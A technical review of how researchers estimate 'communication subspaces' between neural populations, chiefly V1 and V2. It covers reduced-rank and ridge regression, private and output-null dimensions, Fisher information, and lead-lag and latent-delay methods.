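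The regression fits more noise when there are fewer observations. If the target were pure noise, least squares with m source neurons and T independent observations would still explain about m/T of its variance in the fitting data. With Semedo's 90 or so source neurons and 4,000 observations, that is about 2 per cent. With 100 trials instead of 400, it is 9 per cent, which is not much smaller than the 15 per cent of V2's variance that V1 really predicts. Step 2 cannot separate this fitted noise from signal, so it misses weak dimensions. This probably explains why Semedo found only about one dimension per target with 100 trials. The accuracy of his predictions depended only modestly on the number of trials, so a recording can be long enough to measure how well one area predicts another but too short to count the dimensions.

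Limiting the rank makes better use of scarce data. In simulations reported in *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations*, the number of observations needed to recover the explained variance grew in proportion to the number of neurons for reduced-rank regression, and to the square of that number for regression without the rank limit. Going from 10 neurons to 100 would therefore require ten times as much data with the limit and a hundred times as much without it.

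The same preprint tests the one-standard-error rule on simulated data with ten source neurons, ten target neurons and true ranks from 0 to 5. Combined with a test against shuffled data, the rule recovered the true rank in most simulations. Its main error was a mild underestimate at rank 5, the highest rank tested. When the populations had no link, the full procedure found a false one in 4 per cent of cases, compared with 18 per cent without the shuffle test. A third variable that drove both populations also raised the count unless the researchers removed its effect first, so shared input can add dimensions that don't reflect a connection between the populations.

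### Rank 4 or rank 7

Wu and Pillow reanalysed one of the V1–V2 sessions, with 111 V1 neurons and 37 V2 neurons, and fitted models of rank 1 to 10. Plain reduced-rank regression predicted held-out data best at rank 4. Adding a ridge penalty made the predictions more accurate at every rank, and they kept improving up to rank 7.

Ridge regression adds a penalty λ on the squared size of the weights. This changes only step 1 of the calculation, where W_ridge = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY replaces the least-squares weights. Wu and Pillow chose λ by cross-validation from values between 0 and 10,000, and 5,000 worked best.

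The penalty helps because the data determine some weights less precisely than others. The error variance of a least-squares weight is inversely proportional to the variance of the source along its input direction. In the example above, the error variance is nine times as large for A's weight as for B's. Ridge regression multiplies the weight along a direction with variance σ² by Tσ²/(Tσ² + λ). With T = 4,000 and λ = 5,000, this factor is 0.44 for A and 0.88 for B, so the least certain weights shrink most. With 111 source neurons, many directions have low variance, and their combined errors can hide weak dimensions of the link. In a simulated link of rank 2 between 50 source and 50 target neurons, ridge regression recovered the true weights much more accurately than the plain method when there were few observations.

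The reanalysis weakens any claim that V1 and V2 interact through two or three dimensions. Changing only the estimator raised the best rank in a single session from 4 to 7. Semedo's average of 2.2 is not directly comparable with these ranks, because Semedo used the one-standard-error rule and Wu and Pillow used the peak. Semedo's V2 targets also averaged about 22 neurons after matching for firing rate, while Wu and Pillow's had 37. The low counts are better read as the number of dimensions that stood out from the noise in recordings of that length.

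Seven dimensions are still few for populations of 111 and 37 neurons, and the last ones added carry the least predicted variance because the method orders them that way. Semedo and colleagues' conclusion depends more on whether predicting V2 still takes fewer dimensions than predicting held-out V1. Wu and Pillow fitted only the link to V2, so their result does not show whether ridge regression would raise both counts equally. The gap widened when Semedo and colleagues added trials, which suggests it would survive, but ridge regression may not have the same effect as more trials.

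Neuroscientists now often start from ridge weights. For example, *Vulnerability of short-term memory in a mouse model of Alzheimer's disease* and *Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* both apply the rank limit to them. Comparing these papers' dimension counts with counts from plain regression would confound differences between brain areas with differences between estimators.

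### Choices made before the regression

**Bin width.** Counting spikes over longer windows averages out more of the randomness in spiking, but blurs fast changes and leaves fewer observations. Wu and Pillow advise making bins as wide as possible without exceeding the timescale on which the activity fluctuates. Semedo tried widths from 20 milliseconds to 1 second. Prediction became more accurate as the bins widened, and V2 needed fewer source dimensions than held-out V1 at every width, though the gap was smaller for wide bins. He warns against concluding from this that the subspace depends on timescale. With one-second bins, each orientation has 400 observations instead of 4,000, and the fitted noise described earlier grows to more than 20 per cent of a pure-noise target's variance.

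Other papers use different time windows. *Distributed and dynamical communication* studies a circuit model of V4 and the frontal eye field, an area involved in directing gaze, using separate 20-millisecond windows. *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model* smooths the V1 and V2 recordings with a sliding 100-millisecond window. Neighbouring windows then share most of their spikes, so the data contain far fewer independent observations than rows, and cross-validation can overstate accuracy if it splits neighbouring rows between training and test sets.

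If signals take time to pass between areas, slightly earlier source activity may predict the target best. Wu and Pillow suggest shifting one set of bins by the lag at which the two areas' activity correlates most, or fitting the regression at several lags and keeping the one that predicts best. Shifting helps little when the bins are much wider than the delay. With 100-millisecond bins and a 10-millisecond delay, only about a tenth of the spikes cross into the next bin. Using the best lag improves the prediction, but it does not by itself show which area influences the other.

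**The mean response.** Researchers usually subtract each neuron's average activity before fitting. Otherwise, the regression also has to map the source's average pattern onto the target's, which adds one to the rank unless the averages already lie in the subspaces found from the fluctuations. Semedo subtracted a separate average for each time bin. The dimensions fitted to the remaining fluctuations also captured a significant part of the variation that the stimulus caused, so the subspace did not describe only noise. Dividing each neuron's activity by its standard deviation gave similar results, so the count did not depend on a few very active neurons.

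The choice of average response to subtract also depends on the question. In the model of V4 and the frontal eye field, the populations alternate between active (On) and quiet (Off) states, and the researchers subtracted a separate average for each. With a single average, the switch between states would have counted as a fluctuation shared by both areas.

Semedo fitted each grating separately. When a link is non-linear, each separate fit can find fewer dimensions than the stimuli use together. Suppose a target neuron's activity is the product of two source neurons' activities, y = x1 · x2. For a stimulus that gives average source activities of 10 and 2, small fluctuations change y by about 2Δx1 + 10Δx2. For a stimulus with averages of 2 and 10, the change is about 10Δx1 + 2Δx2. Each fit has rank 1, but the two directions differ and together span a plane, even though the connections are the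 same for both stimuli.

In this way, a link can have a low rank for each stimulus and a high rank across all of them. Fitting all stimuli together does not fully solve the problem. In the example, a single linear fit to one target neuron has rank 1 at most, so it would return one compromise direction and miss the plane. Semedo's count of 5.2 for the pooled gratings also comes from one linear map fitted to all the data, and a wider set of stimuli could have raised it further. Counting the dimensions the areas use across stimuli would require comparing the separately fitted subspaces to see how many dimensions they span together.

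Fitting each stimulus separately allows the link between areas to differ across stimuli and keeps each fit closer to linear. Fitting all stimuli together gives the regression more data and includes interactions that appear only when the stimulus changes.

### Measuring the strength and alignment of a link

Two links of the same rank can differ in how much of the target's activity they account for. Wu and Pillow's communication fraction is the variance of the predicted target activity divided by the total variance of the target:

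CF = Tr[WᵀΣ_X W] / Tr[Σ_Y].

Here Σ_X and Σ_Y are the covariance matrices of the source and the target, and Tr, the trace, adds up the variances on the diagonal. In the example with noise, the fraction is 13/41, or about 0.32. On the fitting data, the fraction lies between 0 and 1, and for plain reduced-rank regression it equals R². Claims about how strongly two areas interact should be based on held-out data, because the fraction on the fitting data includes fitted noise.

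Their input alignment index measures whether the link draws on the source's dominant dimensions. It compares the predicted variance, α_raw = Tr[WᵀΣ_X W], with the largest and smallest values that the same weights could produce if one rotated them in the source's activity space. The largest value, α_max, comes from pairing the strongest weight with the source's largest principal component, the next strongest with the second largest, and so on. The smallest, α_min, comes from pairing the strongest weights with the smallest components. The index is

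α = (α_raw − α_min) / (α_max − α_min),

which is 1 for a perfectly aligned link and 0 for one that is as badly aligned as possible.

In the example, the source variances are 25, 9 and 1, and the squared weights are 4 and 1. The best pairing gives a predicted variance of 4 × 25 + 1 × 9 = 109, and the worst gives 4 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 13. The actual link also gives 13, so its index is 0. If the weight of 2 fell on direction B and the weight of 1 on direction A, the link would have the same rank and the same two weights, but the predicted variance would rise to 37 and the index to (37 − 13)/(109 − 13) = 0.25.

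An index of 0 means only that a different orientation of the same weights would have explained more of the target's variance. The source can still have considerable influence on the target, as in the example, where the link explains almost a third of that variance.

On the target side, Wu and Pillow's output alignment index measures whether the predicted variance falls along large or small principal components of the target, given how much variance each component has. Simply rotating the weights would not work here because it would change the target's own activity. In the example, 9 of the 13 predicted units lie along the target's larger component, with variance 36, and 4 lie along the smaller one, with variance 5. The smaller component could hold at most 5 predicted units, so the split is close to the lowest possible alignment, and the index is 0.2.

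Both indices depend on how one estimates the weights. Ridge regression shrinks weights most along directions where the source varies little, which makes a link look better aligned with the source's dominant dimensions than it is. With 4,000 observations and a penalty of 10,000, the largest in Wu and Pillow's range, the estimated weights in the example would be about 0.57 along A and 0.78 along B instead of 2 and 1. The input alignment index would rise from 0 to about 0.16 even though the true link had not changed.

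## Private dimensions and what "invisible downstream" means

Whichever estimator and rank researchers choose, the regression leaves most of the source's dimensions outside the communication subspace. When Wu and Pillow fitted a link of rank 7 to 111 V1 neurons, the other 104 dimensions counted as private. That makes them sound invisible to V2, but the word "private" covers three claims of very different strength:

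- Exact privacy: the synaptic weights send the pattern to zero, so no neuron in the target area responds to it.
- Approximate privacy: the pattern changes the target's activity by too little to detect.
- Statistical privacy: the pattern does not help to predict the target neurons that the experimenters happened to record.

A regression on recorded activity can support only the statistical claim. *Measuring Stimulus Information Transfer Between Neural Populations through the Communication Subspace* (Weiss and Coen-Cagli, 2024) uses the usual definition, in which a pattern is private if the fitted weight matrix sends it to zero. But any rank-7 fit to 111 neurons contains such patterns, even if every pattern in V1 has some effect on V2.

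### One weight changed, one neuron added

In the seven-neuron example, the target's activity was y1 = x1 + x2, y2 = x3, y3 = x1 + x2 + x3 and y4 = 2·x3, and a step along (1, −1, 0) changed none of it. If one connection were slightly weaker, so that y1 = x1 + 0.9·x2, the same step would raise y1 by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The map would then have rank 3, because y1, y2 and y3 together would determine all three source activities, and no pattern would be exactly private.

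An experimenter would probably miss the change. Suppose the source neurons fluctuate independently with variance 1, and noise adds a variance of 10 to y1. The source then explains about 15 per cent of y1's variance, as V1 did for V2 in Semedo's recordings. Activity along (1, −1, 0) explains only 0.04 per cent of it. With 4,000 observations, its estimated effect would be about 1.4 times the standard error, and reaching two standard errors would take 8,000. The usual rules for choosing the rank would therefore give a rank of 2.

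An effect too small to detect can still matter. The target's response depends on the size of the activity as well as the weights, so a swing of 20 along (1, −1, 0) moves y1 by 2, about as much as one step along (1, 1, 0). Small changes can also add up across neurons: a change of 0.1 spikes in each of 1,000 target neurons totals 100 spikes for any later stage that pools them.

Suppose the weights have their original values and there is a fifth target neuron, y5 = x1 − x2, that the electrodes don't record. A step along (1, −1, 0) raises y5 by 2, but this pattern still doesn't predict the activity of any recorded neuron.

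| Link | Effect of a step along (1, −1, 0) | True rank | What a regression on y1 to y4 would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | none | 2 | rank 2 |
| y1 = x1 + 0.9·x2 | y1 rises by 0.1 | 3 | rank 2, unless the recording is long |
| Original weights and an unrecorded y5 = x1 − x2 | y5 rises by 2 | 3 | rank 2, however long the recording |

A recording could easily miss such a neuron. Semedo's matched V2 groups had 22 neurons on average. If 5 per cent of V2's neurons responded to some V1 pattern, a random sample of 22 would include none of them about a third of the time. If 1 per cent responded, the sample would miss them all 80 per cent of the time.

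A statistically private dimension can also be correlated with the target. Suppose x1 − x2 has a correlation of 0.6 with x3 and none with x1 + x2. The weights still send (1, −1, 0) to zero, but x1 − x2 on its own would explain 36 per cent of the noise-free variance of y2, because it carries information about x3. It adds nothing once x3 is in the regression. The Simons Foundation article describes V1 activity outside the subspace as uncorrelated with V2. That is true of the dimensions Semedo kept in his deletion test, because he chose them to be uncorrelated with the predictive ones, but other dimensions at right angles to the predictive ones can still be correlated with V2.

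Proving that a dimension is exactly private requires knowing the weights, which is possible in a transformer or a brain–computer interface. In *Constraints on neural redundancy*, subjects move a cursor by changing the activity of tens of neurons, and the experimenter sets the map from that activity to the cursor's velocity. With 50 neurons and a two-dimensional velocity, 48 dimensions have no effect on the cursor. They are private only with respect to the cursor, since other parts of the brain still receive the activity.

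A V1 neuron that sends no fibre to V2 has direct weights of exactly zero, so its axis is private as far as direct connections go. Among neurons that do project to V2, an activity pattern is exactly private only if its weighted inputs cancel in every target neuron, and any scatter in the weights would disrupt that cancellation.

### Preparing a movement without making it

Researchers who study movement already knew private dimensions as "output-null" dimensions. Neurons in the primary motor cortex (M1) and the dorsal premotor cortex (PMd) project to the spinal cord, and they become active while an animal is still waiting to move. The standard explanation for why the muscles stay quiet was that this activity is a weaker version of movement activity and stays below a threshold. Another was that inhibitory neurons act as a gate. *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and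 execution* reports few or no such inhibitory neurons in its recordings, and suggests that a gate may not be necessary. Many patterns of PMd activity would evoke exactly the same activity in M1, so preparation could use patterns that make no difference downstream.

Kaufman and colleagues (2014) tested this idea in monkeys that saw a target, waited for a signal, and then reached for the target along a straight or curved path. The researchers recorded from PMd and M1, reduced the activity to its principal components, and fitted a linear map from those components to the electrical activity of the arm muscles during the movement. The output-null dimensions are the patterns that this map sends to zero, and the output-potent dimensions are the patterns at right angles to them. The researchers then applied the same map to activity from the delay before the movement.

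Output-null dimensions had to exist, because there are more neurons than muscles. The experiment tested whether preparatory activity stayed within them, and it mostly did. The linear map predicted almost no muscle activity during the delay, and most of the variance of the preparatory activity lay along output-null dimensions. If preparatory activity had been a copy of movement activity at 30 per cent strength, the map would have predicted 30 per cent of the muscle activity seen during movement, and the split between null and potent dimensions would have been the same as during movement. Kaufman and colleagues also applied the analysis to the link from PMd to M1, with M1 in place of the muscles.

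*Cortical activity in the null space* (Lebedev, 2017) compares this result with older population-vector work by Georgopoulos and colleagues. A population vector adds up the preferred directions of many neurons, each weighted by its firing rate, so it is a linear map of the same form. In a very similar task, Georgopoulos and colleagues found that M1's population vector already pointed in the direction of the coming movement during the delay, so some of the activity was output-potent. The two findings may be compatible, because even a very short vector can point in that direction, and Lebedev notes that the size of the output-potent part in the older data is unclear. He suggests running Kaufman and colleagues' analysis on that data.

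The two tasks also differed in where the monkeys looked. Kaufman and colleagues' monkeys had to keep their eyes on the central point during the delay and could look away once they moved, while Georgopoulos and colleagues' monkeys could look where they liked. Gaze angle affects firing in both M1 and PMd, so some of the difference Kaufman and colleagues found between preparation and movement might come from the eyes or from attention. Alternatively, Georgopoulos and colleagues' monkeys may have looked at the target in both periods, making the activity look more alike than it was. Requiring the monkeys to fixate during the reach as well would help separate the two explanations.

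Lebedev also objects that regression weights need not correspond to connections, because a common input can make cortex and muscles vary together. The same objection applies to V1 and V2. He is not surprised that a map fitted to one part of a task gives no meaningful output in another. For instance, decoders trained on forward walking do not work for backward walking. Small predicted muscle activity during the delay is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. He finds it more surprising that so much of the delay activity lies in the null space.

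Later work supports the separation between preparation and movement in several settings. *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* compared cued, self-initiated and quasi-automatic reaches. In all three, the same preparatory patterns came before the movement patterns, though by only a few tens of milliseconds in the quasi-automatic reaches. So the preparatory patterns do not arise only because a monkey is made to wait. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* applied the analysis separately to many brain regions in a licking task and reports orthogonal dynamics around the action across the brain. It defined movement dimensions by how closely their activity resembled that of the nuclei that drive licking, so these null dimensions are also statistical.

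*Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* (Darlington and Lisberger, 2020) reports evidence against a null space in a different system. It studies the part of the monkey's frontal eye fields that helps control smooth pursuit, the slow eye movements that follow a moving object. While the monkey holds its gaze still, activity there rises in parallel with the visual-motor gain, which is how strongly visual motion drives the eyes. Darlington and Lisberger propose that the area's output sets this gain rather than commanding movement. If eye speed is gain times target speed, raising the gain from 0.5 to 1 has no effect while the target is still. Preparatory activity could then reach downstream areas in full without causing movement.

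They also found that preparatory changes in firing predict the movement, which they treat as evidence against the null-space account. On its own, this seems like weaker evidence than the gain mechanism, because preparation should also shape the movement that follows under a null-space account.

Models suggest that privacy in a motor system may be only approximate. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* models circuits linking the thalamus and cortex. In the model, preparatory activity ends in the null space but strays slightly outside it early on. Without a further gate, this straying makes the simulated hand drift. Networks with a penalty on premature movement can prepare quickly inside the null space, but they need continuous feedback to stay there.

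### Null and potent modes in V1 and V2

Thivierge and Pilzak (2022), in *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model*, applied these ideas to V1 and V2. They began with a model in which a sender network of 100 neurons drives a receiver network of the same size. They used singular value decomposition to split the sender's activity into modes, chose some to be null, or private, and solved for connection weights that transmitted only the others, the potent modes. The null modes could be ones with little variance or the one with the most.

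They then varied the proportion of null modes from 1 to 100 per cent, running the model 100 times at each level. Mean firing rates, correlations between pairs of neurons and the average size of the weights did not change systematically. Only the sparsity of the connections rose with the number of null modes. Two areas can therefore have strongly correlated neurons while most of the sender's patterns are private, so average correlations don't show how many patterns are private.

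Thivierge and Pilzak also argue that null modes do not require sender neurons to change their activity in opposite directions. This is true, but the neurons' effects still have to cancel in the receiver. For example, two sender neurons with weights of +1 and −1 onto the same target neuron have no net effect on it when their activity rises by the same amount.

To apply the idea to recordings, they developed a "null ratio" that estimates the proportion of null modes. The sender was 37 V1 neurons, and the receiver was either 37 V2 neurons or 37 other V1 neurons. The ratio was above 0.5 between V1 and V2, so more than half of the modes were null. The ratios within V1 formed two clusters, and a large share of them were below 0.5. This agrees with Semedo's finding that V2 depends on fewer V1 dimensions than other V1 neurons do, but the recordings come from the same three animals, so it is not an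 independent replication.

Unlike Kaufman and colleagues' shares of variance, the null ratio counts null dimensions regardless of how much activity lies along them, because it is computed by projecting a complete set of unit-length modes onto the null space. In the version of the seven-neuron example where one of the three dimensions was null and carried 82 per cent of the variance, a count would give only a third.

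The fits behind the null ratio are also weaker than they look. Thivierge and Pilzak fitted the weights separately to each 1.28-second presentation of a grating. Each fit therefore had about 13 separate 100-millisecond windows for 37 source neurons, and a regression with fewer independent observations than inputs can fit almost anything. The fits explained 96 per cent of V2's variance on average, compared with the 15 per cent that Semedo could predict in left-out data. Thivierge and Pilzak describe no test on left-out data.

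The ratio also varied from one presentation to the next, though synapses probably change little in that time. Thivierge and Pilzak suspect that swings in population activity caused the variation. They doubt that the trials were too short, because one second was enough in their simulations. However, the simulated receiver had no noise of its own, so real recordings may need more data.

V1's null space may have looked large partly because the monkeys saw gratings. A few principal components can describe gratings, but natural images typically need a dozen or more. If so, some of the V1 patterns that are private during gratings may affect V2 when the animal sees a natural scene.

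### What private activity could be for

Every low-rank link has private dimensions, whether or not they serve a purpose. Evidence that they are useful has to come from what the activity along them does.

An area may use its private dimensions for its own computations and send on only the result. *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024), a review of the motor work, describes output-null activity as essential to the overall computation even though it does not drive the output directly. For this to work, connections within the area must turn private activity into activity that the target responds to. Suppose that, in the seven-neuron example, a step along (1, −1, 0) becomes a step along (1, 1, 0) a tenth of a second later. The target does not respond at first, and then y1 and y3 rise by 2. The direction (1, −1, 0) would look private in a regression on simultaneous activity,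 but not in one with the right lag.

Preparation is an example of this. *Conservation of preparatory neural events* supports the hypothesis that preparatory activity sets the starting state of the network that then generates the movement. When reaches were self-initiated, preparatory activity grew until just before the movement began, which fits this role better than the role of holding the movement back.

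Private activity can also carry signals for another area, as in Semedo's simulation with two targets. Thivierge and Pilzak speculate that potent modes carry the input an animal attends to, while ignored input stays in the null space.

### How noise affects the information passed on

Both the private and the communication subspace can hold information about a stimulus. Weiss and Coen-Cagli calculate how much each holds with linear Fisher information,

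J = dᵀΣ⁻¹d,

where d is the change in each neuron's average activity per unit change in the stimulus, and Σ is the covariance of the trial-to-trial fluctuations. The higher J is, the smaller the change in the stimulus that the best linear decoder can detect. For one neuron, J is the squared change in its average divided by its variance.

Let P be the projection onto the communication subspace and Q = I − P the projection onto the private subspace. The information that a decoder could get from the communication subspace alone is

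J_cs = dᵀP(PΣP)⁺Pd,

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a version of the inverse for matrices that have none. Replacing P with Q gives the private information. Neither can exceed J, but the two can add up to more than J if the same fluctuations affect both subspaces.

For example, take a source with one communication dimension and one private dimension. A change in the stimulus shifts the average activity by 1 along each, and the fluctuations have variance 1 along each, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. Each dimension alone has an information of 1, but the two together have only 4/3. Weiss and Coen-Cagli write the total as three terms:

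J = dᵀPΣ⁻¹Pd + dᵀQΣ⁻¹Qd + 2dᵀPΣ⁻¹Qd.

Here the terms are 4/3, 4/3 and −4/3, and the negative one corrects for the overlap. In their simulations, this term was most negative when the two subspaces had similar numbers of dimensions.

The first term is also larger than the 1 the target can receive. It is the information the whole source would have if the stimulus affected only the communication dimension. A decoder that could read the private dimension could use it to estimate and subtract the shared noise. The target can't do that, so it loses information even if private activity does not depend on the stimulus.

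Noise added inside the communication subspace reduces the information the target receives. In the example, raising the variance there from 1 to 4 cuts the information from 1 to 0.25, while extra noise confined to the private dimension leaves it at 1. Signals confined to private dimensions don't change the target's information either. Weiss and Coen-Cagli simulated 50 source and 50 target neurons with a link of rank 5, and multiplied the private part of the source's average stimulus responses by 1.5. This increased the source's information but left the target's unchanged.

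That result relied on the assumption that noise did not change with the average responses. In cortex, neurons that fire more also vary more, and when the simulation included this, the extra private signal lowered the information that reached the target. Suppose a target neuron responds to 2·x1 + x2, and each source neuron's variance equals its average. Moving the averages from (10, 10) to (14, 2) is a private change, since 2·x1 + x2 stays at 30. But the variance of the sum rises from 4·10 + 10 = 50 to 4·14 + 2 = 58, which cuts the information by 14 per cent. So a private pattern can leave the target's average input unchanged but still make that input noisier.

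Noise that arises in the target also affects transmission only in some directions. Weiss and Coen-Cagli started with a noise variance of 50 in each target neuron and added 100 in every direction, which weakened transmission. The same total extra noise weakened transmission more when concentrated in the directions the source can drive. Adding variance of 500 in the other directions made no difference.

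How much of the target's information survives this added noise depends on the source's code. *Robust information propagation through noisy neural circuits* compares two model populations with the same 100 average response curves and the same total information, but different patterns of noise. One population lost more information than the other when noise was added. For example, a signal of 1 with variance 1 and a signal of 3 with variance 9 both have an information of 1. If the target adds noise with variance 1, the first drops to 1/2 and the second only to 9/10.

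The dimensions with the most variance do not necessarily hold the most information. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* found that information about the direction of visual motion was poorly aligned with the dimensions in which activity fluctuated most. So even though the V1 dimensions that predict V2 are not V1's dominant ones, they could still carry much of the information about the stimulus. If they do, the small fluctuations along these dimensions might leave that information more exposed to noise in V2, unless the connections amplify it.

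Weiss and Coen-Cagli have tried the division only on simulated populations in which the target got all its stimulus information from the source through a known linear map. In a recording, the division depends on an estimate of the subspace. If a link has seven dimensions and the regression finds only two, the calculation will assign the information in the other five to the private subspace, even though it reaches the target.

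## Whether the shared fluctuations are signals sent from one area to the other

A regression can class a V1 dimension as private even though activity along it affects V2, or place a dimension in the communication subspace even though activity along it has no effect on V2.

The claim that V1 sends signals to V2 through a few dimensions rests on four statements:

- V1's fluctuations predict V2's fluctuations in left-out data.
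- V1's activity causes the part of V2's activity that it predicts.
- The effect travels along fibres from V1 to V2, not through other areas.
- The V1 patterns that predict V2 are the ones that affect it, so the number of predictive dimensions is also the number through which V1 transmits.

A regression measures only how activity in the two areas fluctuates together. Wu and Pillow therefore consider the term "communication subspace" misleading, because it implies that someone has measured signals passing between regions. The same estimate could come from a third region that sends input to both areas, or from signals that run from the target to the source.

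### A subspace without a connection

Take three source neurons and one target neuron with no fibres between them. A third area sends a fluctuating signal c to source neurons 1 and 2 and to the target:

x1 = c + e1
x2 = c + e2
x3 = e3
y = c + n

The signal and the noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. Regressing y on the source neurons gives weights of 1/3, 1/3 and 0, and the prediction explains a third of y's variance, more than twice the share of V2's variance that V1 explained. The estimated communication subspace is the line through (1, 1, 0), which leaves (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as private directions. The result looks like a rank-1 link, but raising the activity of neurons 1 and 2 would not change y.

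If a few signals, such as the animal's arousal, reach both areas, they produce a subspace with at most that many dimensions, so a low dimension count is not evidence against common input.

If the target neuron instead excites source neurons 1 and 2, the regression again returns the line through (1, 1, 0), which is now the pattern that the source receives. Swapping the roles of source and target in the regression doesn't reveal the direction of the signals either. The least-squares weights are Σ_X⁻¹Σ_XY in one direction and Σ_Y⁻¹Σ_YX in the other, where Σ_XY holds the covariances between the two populations and Σ_YX is its transpose. Multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't change the rank, and a matrix has the same rank as its transpose. Apart from estimation error, both regressions therefore have the same number of dimensions, whichever area drives the other.

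Semedo's controls rule out some of these possibilities for V1 and V2. Subtracting the average responses removed the stimulus as a common cause. Prediction was much weaker in sessions where the receptive fields were far apart, so a fluctuation covering the whole visual cortex evenly cannot account for most of the main result. However, a third area that sends fibres to matching places in V1 and V2 would also make the two areas less correlated when their receptive fields are far apart.

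### Which area leads

If V1 drives V2, a change in V1 should come slightly before the matching change in V2. Semedo, Jasper and colleagues (2022), in *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas*, looked for such a lead in the V1–V2 recordings from the 2019 study. They also analysed five sessions of V1–V4 recordings from two awake monkeys that kept their eyes on a fixed point, with an average of 67 V1 and 59 V4 neurons. Feedforward signals run from V1 to V2 or V4, and feedback signals run the other way.

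For each moment in the trial, the researchers counted V1's spikes in one window and V2's in a window shifted by some lag, then used canonical correlation analysis to find the strongest correlation between the areas. They repeated this at many lags. If the correlation peaks when the V2 window comes later, V1 leads.

About 160 milliseconds after the grating appeared, V1 led V2 by 3 milliseconds in an example session. The lead averaged 2.2 milliseconds across the five sessions after the slow part of the correlation was removed. After the screen went blank, the correlation had a broad peak with V2 ahead by about 15 milliseconds. In the awake monkeys, V1 led V4 by about 25 milliseconds soon after the grating appeared, but V4 led V1 by 125 milliseconds after onset.

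These leads did not appear between two halves of the same area. They also disappeared when the researchers paired V1 activity from one trial with V2 activity from another, so they do not come from V1 responding to the stimulus earlier than V2.

The imbalance between the directions is small. The researchers measured it with a feedforward ratio, (F − B)/(F + B), where F is the area under the curve at lags where V1 leads and B is the area where V2 or V4 leads. For V1 and V2, the ratio averaged −0.005 late in the grating and −0.040 in the blank interval, when V1's share of the area was 48 per cent. For V1 and V4, it fell from 0.088 to −0.038, which took V1's share from about 54 to 48 per cent. Slow fluctuations raise the curve almost equally at positive and negative lags, which pulls the ratio towards zero, so a signal with a clear direction could be more lopsided than these figures suggest.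 But most of the correlation between the areas favours neither direction.

The patterns that the areas shared also changed over the trial. The researchers found the patterns that were best correlated between the areas in one period, then measured how much correlation they captured in another period, as a fraction of what patterns fitted to that other period captured. A value of 1 would mean both sets of patterns captured the same amount.

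| Period in which the V1–V2 patterns were found | Early in grating | Middle of grating | Late in grating | Blank screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in grating | – | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Late in grating | 0.64 | 0.94 | – | 0.45 |
| Blank screen | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.52 | – |

The patterns were stable from the middle to the late part of the grating, but those from the early period, when V1 led, were a poor fit for the activity in the blank interval, when V2 led. The same neurons took part in both periods. Semedo and colleagues conclude that feedforward and feedback signals involve separate activity patterns in the same V1 neurons, so feedback need not disturb the signals V1 sends onward.

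These results make the 2019 study harder to interpret. Its regression used activity from 160 to 1,160 milliseconds after the grating appeared, and over this period V1's lead faded until neither area led. Its 100-millisecond windows were also far too wide to detect a 3-millisecond lead. The subspace it found therefore probably mixes patterns that V1 sends with patterns that reflect feedback to V1 or other input shared by both areas. The separate patterns found in 2022 suggest that this mixing could have added dimensions.

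A lead does not prove transmission either. If a third area's signal took 5 milliseconds to reach V1 and 8 to reach V2, V1 would lead by 3 milliseconds even with no connection between them. Semedo and colleagues still have good reasons to think the early feedforward signal is direct. They recorded from V1's output layers and V2's input layers, the lead matches the conduction time between the areas, and the sharp peak was missing when the receptive fields did not match. A third area could produce the same results only if its fibres followed the same map of the visual field and its signal reached V2 later than V1 by that same interval.

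The evidence for direct feedback is weaker. The feedback peak was broad, and the researchers suggest that it may involve paths through several synapses, or feedback to both areas from more distant ones. V2's lead during the blank interval also appeared in the sessions with distant receptive fields. This fits direct feedback, because feedback fibres spread more widely than feedforward ones, but a signal that reaches much of the cortex and arrives in V2 slightly earlier would produce the same pattern.

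### Models that give each signal its own delay

The curves combine everything that the two areas share at a given moment, so they can mix signals travelling in opposite directions at the same time. *Uncovering motifs of concurrent signaling across multiple neuronal populations* (Gokcen, Jasper and colleagues, 2023) extended an earlier method, delayed latents across groups (DLAG, 2022), from two populations to any number. As Gokcen describes it, DLAG splits each area's activity into variables specific to that area and variables that both areas share, then sorts the shared ones into feedforward and feedback by their estimated delays.

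In the extended version, mDLAG, the activity of population m at time t is

y_m(t) = C_m x_m(t) + d_m + ε_m,

where x_m holds the time courses of a few hidden signals, or latents. Each column of C_m is the pattern in which one latent appears across the population's neurons, d_m is the average activity, and ε_m is noise that is independent for each neuron. A latent has the same time course in every population except for a shift in time. The model assumes that the course is smooth, so the correlation between its value in population 1 at time t1 and its value in population 2 at time t2 is approximately

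exp(−Δt²/2τ²), with Δt = (t2 − D2) − (t1 − D1).

Here τ sets how quickly the latent changes, and D1 and D2 are its delays in the two populations. The correlation is highest when t2 − t1 equals D2 − D1. Population 1 leads if D2 − D1 is positive, and population 2 leads if it is negative. Each latent has its own pattern and delays, so V1 can lead V2 in one latent while V2 leads V1 in another. The fit also shrinks a latent's pattern towards zero in any population where the latent explains little, which identifies the populations that share it.

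In a simulation, one latent passed from population A to B to C and another passed from C to B to A, each taking 15 milliseconds per step. Gokcen and colleagues recovered both signals, with an average delay error of 0.16 milliseconds. Group factor analysis, which does not model delays, returned two latents that each mixed both signals. This simulation had 1,000 trials and little noise. In a harder one with seven latents, 100 trials and noise ten times as strong as the signal, the average error was still only 1.14 milliseconds. Both simulations followed the model's assumptions, so they show that the fitting works but not that cortical signals have this form.

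In the V1–V2 recordings, mDLAG found latents that belonged to one area alone and shared latents running in both directions. This agrees with the 2019 and 2022 studies, but all of them used the same recordings. The shared latents also include activity that the grating drives. Gokcen and colleagues subtracted each neuron's average within each trial, which removes slow drift but keeps responses locked to the stimulus. Some latents had a periodic structure matching the drifting stripes. The stimulus is therefore a common cause again, and part of a delay between the areas may be the difference in how long the stimulus takes to reach them.

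They then recorded from V1, V2 and V3d, another visual area, in two anaesthetised monkeys. In the session they examined most closely, the receptive fields in V1 and V3d largely overlapped, while those in V2 lay elsewhere. V1 and V3d shared latents that did not involve V2, and these ran from V1 to V3d. V2 shared little with the other two areas beyond a single latent that involved all three. This matches the expectation that areas exchange more when they process the same part of the visual field, although it comes from one session.

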